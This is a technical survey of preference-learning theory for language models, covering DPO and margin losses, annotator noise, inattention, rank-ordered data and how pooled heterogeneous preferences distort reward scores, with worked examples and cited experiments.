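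The proof needs only one pair. Suppose annotators always prefer A to B, and no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. The lowest possible logistic loss is about 0.688. The model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.693, so its excess loss is 0.005. But Mohri and Zhong count its tie as a mistake, so its ranking error is 1, while the best model's is 0. (A model that scored B very slightly above A would also work.) With a single pair, both corrections are zero, so Γ(0.005) must be at least 1. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller limits on the score difference extends this bound to every excess loss, however small.

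The theorem shows that no single formula converts excess loss into a useful limit on ranking error for every distribution. A developer who knows only that her model is within 0.005 of the lowest possible loss can't conclude that it ranks the responses correctly.

In the example, the model with the lowest loss still puts A above B, so the example doesn't show that the loss has the wrong minimum. It also doesn't show that many pairs can be in the wrong order when the loss is near zero, although the paper's abstract makes that claim. The loss in the example never falls below 0.688. Each misordered pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.069, at most 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

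It is also doubtful that language models meet the assumptions. If prompts and responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs, so the gaps the class can produce can't become arbitrarily small. If training can scale the scores up without limit, no pair has a maximum gap. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) applies an earlier version of the theorem to linear models and networks with constrained weights, where the assumption is more natural.

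The main practical concern is pairs of nearly identical responses. Misordering them often matters little, but it can matter a great deal if they differ by one digit in a medicine's dose. Mao and colleagues proposed letting the model abstain, for a fixed penalty, when two items are too similar. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the best setting lowered the total loss only from 8.33% to 8.25%, which is within the variation between runs. Judging from their figures, the model misordered about 11% of the most similar pairs and 8% of the rest, so similar pairs were only somewhat harder.

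### What a margin adds

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a margin. Suppose every model in the class separates every two responses by at least γ, measured in DPO's log-ratio before multiplying by β. They prove that:

excess ranking error + M ≤ (excess loss + M′) / (βγ)

The factor βγ is the logistic loss for being wrong by γ minus the loss for being right by γ. If the corrections are zero and βγ is 1, an excess loss of 0.05 guarantees an excess ranking error of at most 5 percentage points. If βγ is 0.1, the bound for the same excess loss rises to 50 points.

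An ordinary network can't satisfy this requirement. If it scores A above B for one prompt and B above A for another, and its scores change continuously between the two prompts, the gap must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss instead. With d as the preferred response's lead, now measured in scores, the logistic version is:

log(1 + exp(−(d − γ)))

This loss has a bound for any class of models, but the bound includes an extra term due to the margin. If the model can't separate responses by more than 1 and the developer sets a margin of 3, this term is at least 0.70. The bound then allows an error rate of 70% even if some model in the class ranks every pair correctly.

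The extra term also keeps the margin from making the bound useful in the one-pair example. With a maximum gap of 0.01 and a margin of 1, the term is 0.994, so the bound is barely better than before. A bound of the same form holds without a margin. Mohri and Zhong's proofs show only that a margin can improve the constants, although they call it necessary for consistency.

They also prove a positive result for ordinary DPO. Suppose the data contain finitely many pairs, annotators never contradict each other, and the model can rank every pair correctly and scale up its logits freely. Driving the loss to zero then puts every pair in the right order. With 10,000 equally common pairs, for example, one mistake adds at least about 0.00007 to the average loss, so if the average is lower than that, the model ranks every pair correctly. But the result covers only pairs in the data, and the loss can't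 reach zero when annotators disagree about a pair.

With disagreement, a margin also changes what the scores mean. These are the gaps that minimise the logistic loss for a single pair:

| Preference probability | No margin | Margin of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 2.88 |

If the true utilities are 2, 1 and 0, those scores fit all three pairs when the loss has no margin. With the margin, the two smaller gaps add up to 3.30, but the gap between the first response and the last would have to be 2.88, so no scores fit all three pairs. The margin loss therefore no longer recovers the utility, even when the Bradley-Terry model is true.

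### Margins that depend on the responses

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between two completely different answers. Mohri and Zhong's method, Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to how different the responses are. They measure this difference with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. For code, they suggest counting edits instead.

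However, responses that differ in meaning can be close in value. SA-DPO would set a large margin between the secular and religious replies to the grieving user because their meanings differ greatly, even though annotators in the two-camp example are split 52 to 48.

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with ordinary DPO and with *SimPO* (2024), which uses a fixed margin and no reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 examples from UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller dataset, DPO-Mix-7k, and set SA-DPO's average margin equal to SimPO's. The table gives the share of test pairs in the right order, averaged over five runs:

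| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The exception is the most ambiguous pairs, where SA-DPO beats DPO by 11 points.

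In a test of generated text, SA-DPO's responses beat ordinary DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts, as judged by PairRM, a model trained to compare responses. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 52% to 65%. The test doesn't show whether training with the adaptive margin produces better responses than training with a fixed one.

Another experiment is harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, ordinary DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong credit the relaxed margin, but ordinary DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO's is close to zero for nearly identical responses, so the two losses are almost the same. SA-DPO also ended with a larger gap between the responses (6.3, against 1.7 for ordinary DPO), although relaxing a constraint should make the gap smaller.

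They also argue that losses that grow faster for large mistakes work better when the model can't reach the margin. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, with a small adapter that limits how much training can change the model. Final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubed hinge loss. People often disagree about which response is better, so the model probably reached 99.7% by memorising the labels, including the mistaken ones.

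A model that ranks responses more accurately doesn't always write better ones. In *SimPO*'s experiments, raising the margin improved ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of generated answers, rose at first and then fell.

### When the model can't represent the utility

A restricted model can put responses in the wrong order even at the exact minimum of the loss. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses and one trainable number, t. The true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the model can only produce scores of −t, t and 0. C's score is always halfway between the other two, so no value of t ranks A first, B second and C third.

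If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the logistic loss is minimised at t ≈ −0.43, which gives the order A, C, B. If they compare B with C four times as often as the other pairs, the minimum moves to a positive t, which gives the order B, C, A. A, the best response, is then ranked last, even though the data are unlimited and come from a Bradley-Terry model, and the optimiser finds the minimum.

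A separate reward model that could represent all three utilities would avoid this. Reinforcement learning on that model's scores would make A more likely and B less likely, even with the same one-number language model. Gopalan and colleagues' alternative, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's score during training. A Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% when trained with DPO. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that DPO was reversing preferences as it does in the example.

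### How often do trained models rank pairs correctly?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked how often language models assign a higher probability to the preferred response. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, such as Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. On one dataset, the figure was only 40–42%. Longer responses have lower probabilities, and annotators often prefer them, so dividing log-probabilities by length raised that figure to 53–54%. They calculated that perfect training would typically give 93–99% without this adjustment, assuming the recorded votes equal the true preference probabilities.

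Part of the shortfall comes from Chen and colleagues' test, which checks whether the preferred response is more likely, because the response with the higher DPO score isn't always more likely. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response e^20 times as likely as the preferred one, which can easily happen with long texts. With β = 0.1, the preferred response must score more than 2 points higher to be more likely. If 73% of annotators prefer it, the correct lead is only 1. A perfectly trained model would score the pair correctly and still fail the test. Chen and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that a model generates text from its probabilities, not its scores.

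They also followed models through DPO training. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order. Accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only later, when the model was already overfitting, so stopping early was sensible even though more training would have corrected more pairs. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising.

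### New responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, measured the accuracy of the scores themselves. They trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback in two ways, as reward models with a separate score output and as DPO models:

| Test pairs | Reward model | DPO score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
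| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Both methods used the same data, logistic loss and starting models, so the differences come from how each model generalises. A reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A DPO score depends on the probabilities of the exact words in the response, so raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase.

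In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. The reward models and the DPO scores both ranked every training pair correctly. On paraphrases of those responses, the reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the DPO scores ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than chance. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one-word responses and fixed internal representations, DPO scores can fit the training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on words that weren't in it.

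In another test, the task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. DPO scores picked out the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, although the same models never generated one. DPO's weakness therefore isn't that a model must be able to write a good answer before it can recognise one.

More recent results also favour separate reward models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ordered 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% for a reward model of the same size. The DPO model picked the best of several responses 31% of the time, and the reward model did so 49% of the time. The two models had different training data, so the type of score may explain only part of the gap.

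## How does noise in human rankings distort the scores?

Suppose that every response has one true utility, all annotators share it, and the network can represent it. Annotators still make mistakes. If those mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce pattern, they average out as the dataset grows. With other kinds of noise, more data only bring the scores closer to the wrong values. (Disagreement between people who want different things isn't noise, and the next section covers it.)

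### Random flips

Suppose annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time. If they mean to pick A over B with probability p, they click A with probability 0.1 + 0.8p.

| True utility gap | Win rate without flips | Win rate with flips | Log-odds with flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
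| 10 | nearly 100% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

Flipped rankings still favor the better response in each pair, but they shrink large utility gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the gaps no longer add up. Suppose A's utility is 2 above B's, B's is 2 above C's, and 10% of comparisons are flipped. The log-odds are then 1.42 for A over B and for B over C. These sum to 2.83 before rounding, but the log-odds for A over C are only 2.05, which violates the loop condition. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, minimizing the logistic loss gives scores of 1.21, 0 and −1.21, when the true utilities are 2, 0 and −2.

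Randomly flipping 10% of the labels can't change the order of the scores if annotators compare every pair equally often. The flips turn a Borda score of b into 0.1 + 0.8b, which preserves the order, and the logistic loss ranks responses by Borda score. But the order can change if annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With the flips, A scores 2.05 above D. B scores 1.12 above C, and C scores 1.12 above D, so B scores 2.24 above D and ranks ahead of A. Because the compared pairs form no loop, the Bradley-Terry model fits the noisy data perfectly, so checking the fit doesn't reveal the error.

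A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. If the rate is 10%, she replaces each predicted probability q in the loss with 0.1 + 0.8q, which moves the minimum back to the true gaps. Wu and colleagues mention two methods, cDPO and rDPO, that correct DPO for flipped labels. If she doesn't know the rate, she can estimate it from how far the log-odds are from adding up, but only if the data contain loops of comparisons and the rest of the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

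### Noise of unknown shape

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked which noise distributions produce the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models when independent noise from the same distribution is added to each response's utility. For pairs, the Gumbel distribution (which Yellott calls the double exponential) gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities, but so do some others, because only the difference between the two noise terms matters. When people also choose among three responses, only the Gumbel distribution gives the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

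A perfect Bradley-Terry fit on pairs therefore doesn't prove that Plackett-Luce describes the rankings. If the noise had one of the non-Gumbel distributions that also produce Bradley-Terry probabilities on pairs, fitting Bradley-Terry to all the pairs in complete rankings would still recover the utilities, but minimizing the Plackett-Luce loss generally wouldn't. Yellott considers those distributions mathematically acceptable but unappealing, so this exact case is probably rare, and noise that is only roughly Gumbel is a more realistic worry.

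Yellott also found an intuitive condition that singles out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and later from ten identical servings of each. We would expect the same chance of coffee both times. If every serving gets its own noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With normal noise, the drink with the highest utility would be more likely to be chosen from the larger selection. In reward modelling, the fitted gaps can therefore depend on how many responses an annotator sees at once.

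A developer can also estimate the shape of the noise. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

F can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1, and training fits it together with the scores. But the gaps between scores have to add up, which limits how far one can stretch them and adjust F to match. With the flipped labels above, A beats B 80.5% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 88.6% of the time. The first two gaps must be equal, so the third is twice as large, and F must reach 80.5% at one unit and 88.6% at two. Kallus proves that a rich enough set of such triples determines the scores up to a constant for each prompt and a common unit. A developer can train a language model without knowing the unit by fixing how far the model may drift from the original, because that limit sets the scale.

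Kallus tested three versions of the method on simulated data with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. All three did about as well as DPO when the noise was logistic. As the noise became less logistic, DPO got worse, and the version that estimates F by smoothing the observed choices consistently did best. A small experiment with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters gave similar but noisier results. The most stable version in that experiment compares pairs with other pairs. If the preferred responses lead by s₁ and s₂ in two comparisons, its loss is log(1 + exp(−(s₁ + s₂))).

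Kallus chose the shape of the noise in both experiments, so they don't show whether human noise differs enough from logistic noise to matter. The method also needs one curve for all pairs. If each pair can have its own curve, and we know only that the better response wins more than half the time, any scores that order every pair correctly fit equally well.

### Inattention

Noise that differs between pairs is likely if some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this as:

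log-odds of A over B = default + attention × (u(A) − u(B))

Here u is the considered utility, the value an annotator would give the response after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much of the utility gap affects the choice, and it can differ from pair to pair. The default is a tendency to pick one response regardless of the gap, perhaps because it comes first or sounds confident. The formula is inspired by economists' theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort, but Xing doesn't derive it from that theory.

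Suppose 60% of annotators pick A over B, which is a log-odds of 0.4. If there is no default, the utility gap could be 0.4 with full attention (1), or 4 with an attention of 0.1 if A's advantage is large but hard to spot. Or B could be better by 1, with full attention and a default of 1.4 in favour of A. More comparisons would measure the 0.4 more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Xing proves that for any utilities and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly.

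Uneven attention can reverse the ranking even when there are no defaults and the majority prefers the better answer in every comparison. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. B and C could be the same answer except for one obvious blunder in C, while A could be a long answer of a different kind that is hard to compare with either.

| Pair | Utility gap | Attention | Log-odds | Prefer the first |
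| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

When each pair is compared equally often, minimizing the logistic loss gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B comes first because it beats C easily, which gives it a Borda score of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for A. Sorting by majority preference would give the right order here, with A first.

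Defaults can be harder to detect. Suppose attention is the same for every pair, and the default is a fixed bonus for each response, such as a bonus for sounding confident. The log-odds then sum to zero around every loop and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but each score is the bonus plus attention times utility. If a hesitant correct answer has a utility of 1 and no bonus, and a confident wrong answer has a utility of 0 and a bonus of 1, then with an attention of 0.5 the wrong answer scores 1 and the correct answer scores only 0.5.

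Low attention also means we need more labels, even when it doesn't mislead. The number needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with 1/attention², even if we know the attention and there is no default. For a gap of 1 and a 5% error rate, Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels with full attention and at least 324 with an attention of 0.1.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008). So giving each model a single score cannot fit these votes exactly, although the best set of scores comes very close.

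The evidence that inattention is the cause is weak. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, as one would expect if code is hard to judge, but there was none for maths prompts, which also need careful checking. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different users and prompts can create the same cyclic pattern.

### Are lower ranks noisier?

An annotator who has picked the best response may put less care into ordering the rest. Suppose three responses have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators make the first choice exactly as Plackett-Luce assumes, but they choose between the remaining two as if their utilities were half as far apart. The Plackett-Luce loss, which weights both stages equally, gives scores of 1.58, 0.60 and 0. The gap between the top two is nearly right at 0.98, but the gap between the bottom two shrinks from 1 to 0.60. A best-of-three softmax uses only the first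 choices, so it recovers 2, 1 and 0.

Economists noticed this kind of shrinkage in consumer surveys decades ago. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimated effects on utility often get steadily smaller as the fit includes lower ranks. Several later studies found the same, and the usual explanation was that people are less certain about the options they like less. Hausman and Ruud corrected for the shrinkage by giving each stage its own noise level, estimated from the data. In the example above, this would recover the true utilities.

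However, the shrinkage may have another cause. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated people who rank by utility plus noise and are equally careful at every rank. The noise was normal, with the same variance as the Gumbel noise that Plackett-Luce assumes. With unlimited data, the fits would be:

| Fitted to | A | B | C |
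| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True utilities | 2.22 | 1.11 | 0 |
| First choices only | 2.33 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Full rankings | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0 |

The scores shrink when the second choice is included, even though nobody ranked carelessly. The usual test for inconsistent ranking gave a false positive in 78% of samples of 500 people, and under Hausman and Ruud's model the second choice appeared about 1.5 times as noisy as the first. *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, by Nair, Bhat and colleagues, compares Plackett-Luce with a ranking model that assumes normal noise. It also concludes that lower ranks may seem unreliable because a model assumes the wrong noise distribution, rather than because ranking is tiring.

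These studies concern consumers, so they don't establish how carefully annotators rank the language model responses they like least. A developer can check whether her scores shrink as she adds lower ranks, but either careless annotators or a wrong assumption about the noise could cause the shrinkage. Using only first choices avoids careless lower ranks, but assuming the wrong shape for the noise can still distort the scores. In the table, the true gaps are equal, but the fit to first choices estimates them as 1.02 and 1.30.

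### Training against the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues designed a loss for rankings that may be wrong in unknown ways. It mixes two Plackett-Luce losses:

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the annotator's ranking) + ρ × (loss on the worst possible ranking)

The worst ranking is the one with the highest loss under the current scores. Wu and colleagues prove that it always lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so finding it only requires sorting them. In the earlier example, where the annotator ranks A over B over C and the scores are 1, 2 and 0, the ordinary loss is 1.53. The worst ranking is C, A, B, with a loss of 3.72, so with ρ = 0.1 the robust loss is 1.75.

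The worst ranking always contradicts the model's own order, so the extra term pulls the scores together even when the data is clean. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.34, and any pair with a majority below 55.6% gets exactly equal scores. The loss also doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the true gap of 2 becomes 1.42 under the ordinary loss and 0.97 under the robust one.

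Wu and colleagues prove that if the scores are linear in the model's parameters and the lists of responses are fixed, the robust loss is convex, and getting within ε of its minimum takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². They don't prove that the scores that minimise the loss are close to the true utilities.

The loss was tested by training Qwen3-8B on corrupted UltraFeedback rankings, with four responses per prompt, and comparing the model's order with the clean rankings of other prompts. In the table, 1 would mean that the two orders always match, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

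| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| A worse response moved to the top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| A worse response moved to the top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss does slightly worse on clean rankings and slightly better on most corrupted ones. Its clearest gain is in the last row, where every training ranking has the wrong response on top and no method does well. With ρ = 0.10, it does worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in every row. The benefit therefore depends on choosing ρ well, which is difficult without some clean rankings to test on.

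In a second experiment, a reward model ranked responses that the language model had just generated. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 28.9% of the time with the robust term (ρ = 0.05) and 23.8% of the time without it. The ranking errors came from the reward model, so this is not direct evidence about human mistakes.

### What more data can remove

With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether the loss models the noise correctly:

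| Noise | Logistic or Plackett-Luce loss | Loss that models the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the loss assumes | Recovers the utilities | Same |
| Flips at a fixed rate | Distorts the gaps, sometimes the order | Recovers the utilities if the rate is known |
| Unknown shape, same for all pairs | Distorts the gaps, sometimes the order | Recovers the utilities except for the unit |
| Noisier lower ranks | Shrinks the lower gaps | Recovers the utilities if the noise is otherwise Gumbel |
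| Attention or defaults that vary by pair | Distorts the gaps, sometimes the order | Can't recover the utilities |

More flexible methods need more data. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) proposes a method for full rankings that lets some options be noisier than others. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rankings, so halving the error takes eight times as many rankings instead of the usual four.

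To account for inattention, a developer needs data other than more choices, such as how long annotators take to choose. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave somewhat more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms often already record response times. But judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers, and an annotator who only skims two answers may choose quickly even if she has missed an important difference.

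## What do the losses recover when annotators want different things?

Suppose every annotator has a coherent utility, but the developer pools their comparisons without recording who made each one. The logistic loss still gives each response a single score, and when all pairs are equally common, it ranks the responses by Borda score. That ranking can differ from the ranking by the annotators' average utility, and no loss trained on the same anonymous pairs can always recover the ranking by average utility.

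### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion she applied. Its motivating example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. That saves most users a little reading, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

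Their experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't know which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, by checking whether it scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
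| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scores the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, probably because such answers look more helpful than a refusal. Any single score must trade off the two criteria, so the experiment shows what goes wrong when the criterion is hidden, but not that Borda trades them off worse than another rule would.

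### Why a Borda order isn't an average-utility order

When annotators make no mistakes, an annotator adds the same amount to her favourite's Borda score whether she loves it or barely prefers it. Give the five people with the coloured items these utilities:

| | Blue | Red | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
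| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Blue has by far the highest average utility. In every pair of responses, a majority prefers the one with the higher average utility, but the logistic loss still ranks red first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general. They also prove that the loss ranks responses by average utility if individual utilities vary around the average independently and with the same distribution for every response. That condition fails when some responses divide people more than others do.

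If the three people valued blue at 2 instead of 10, red would have the highest average utility, but everyone's comparisons would not change.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to recover average utilities, even though people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Suppose we multiply everyone's utilities in any population by 100, then add indifferent people until they make up 99% of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but the original people now choose almost without error and the rest choose at random, so the data show which responses people prefer and almost nothing about how strongly.

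Shirali and colleagues give a reason to choose average utility over other goals. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities leaves its choices unchanged, so a sensible goal shouldn't depend on that constant. Only weighted averages meet this condition, which rules out goals such as maximising the utility of the worst-off group. Averaging still gives more weight to people who choose more carefully, because Bradley-Terry measures each person's utilities in units of the noise in her choices.

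### An extra response can reverse the order

Shirali and colleagues also show how an extra response that is nobody's favourite can change the order of the others. Two groups of equal size have these utilities, and everyone chooses with Bradley-Terry noise:

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

If annotators compare only X and Y, Y wins 50.2% of the time and gets the higher score, which matches the averages. Suppose the developer then adds Z. X beats Z 86% of the time because both groups prefer X, while Y beats Z only 63% of the time because the first group slightly prefers Z. The Borda scores become 0.68 for X and 0.57 for Y, and the logistic loss gives X a score of 1.24, Y 0.92 and Z 0. Adding Z has moved X above Y, which could not happen if all annotators shared a single utility.

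The order also depends on how often Z appears. In a variant where both groups value Z at 4, raising its share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves X ahead of Y. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same problem in real data by estimating the utilities of political groups from their answers to 1,519 survey questions. Changing the sampling could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric car. With even sampling, the third of the four answers came first in the Borda order, although it was every group's second or third choice. The problem therefore seems to arise outside invented examples, though survey answers are a stand-in for chatbot responses here and the utilities depend on an assumed model of choice.

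Full rankings don't remove it. If annotators rank all three responses by Plackett-Luce with their own group's utilities, the losses converge to these scores:

| Loss | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, all pairs | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Best-of-three softmax | 3.95 | 3.98 | 0 |

Like the logistic loss, the Plackett-Luce loss ranks X and Y in the wrong order, and by a wider margin. The softmax loss, which uses only first choices, gets the order right because Z is almost never chosen first and so hardly affects the comparison between X and Y. However, using only first choices causes other, worse failures.

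### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method loses, using a ratio from voting theory called *distortion*. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 3 means users may get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

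In one model of annotator choice, each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she prefers A to B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). A larger β means more consistent choices. If annotators choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

The main step in their proofs is to bound a win rate by average utilities. For β = 4.6:

(win rate of A over B) − 0.5 ≤ 1.15 × (average utility of A) − 0.49 × (average utility of B)

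Let B be the response with the highest average utility. If A wins at least half its comparisons with B, the left side is at least zero, so B's average utility is at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times A's. Nash learning, which trains directly on pairwise preferences, always produces a mixture of responses that wins at least half its comparisons with B, so its distortion is at most 2.34. The response with the highest Borda score may lose to B and has a weaker guarantee.

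No method can do better than 2.34 in general if each annotator makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of annotators value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each other response. But the small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. With slightly different group sizes the split is exact, and the data can't distinguish A from the other responses.

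With c = (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to 1 unless β is small, the bounds are:

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on drift from the original model | Between about β (for large β) and cβ | cβ/2 |
| Limited drift | Can grow exponentially with β | cβ/2 |
| Limited drift, pairs not drawn independently | No finite bound | cβ/2 |

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives the upper bound of cβ for RLHF, about 4.7 in the example, when all pairs have equal weight. Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved a bound that grows with β². In their model, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

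The limit on drift hurts RLHF because the scores may be least accurate for the responses the model can choose between. Suppose 95% of annotators value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A's average utility is nearly four times B's (0.19 against 0.05), and A wins 68% of their direct comparisons. But if C appears in the data 100 times as often as A or B, their scores depend mainly on how often they beat C. B gets the higher score because it beats C 5.9% of the time, while A beats C only 4.8% of the time. If the original model writes A and B equally often but almost never writes C, and the limit on drift keeps C rare, a model trained with RLHF ends up writing mostly B. A model trained with Nash learning would write mostly A, because Nash learning uses the direct comparison between A and B.

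These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the compared responses come from the original model, as they often do in practice. The results would also be worse without noise in people's choices. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) points out that if people always picked the response they valued more, no deterministic rule would have finite distortion without further assumptions.

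The argument that no method can beat 2.34 does not hold for full rankings, because an annotator who ranks A first reveals more than one isolated comparison would. Gölz and colleagues recover the same limit for methods that assign at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. These include RLHF and Nash learning.

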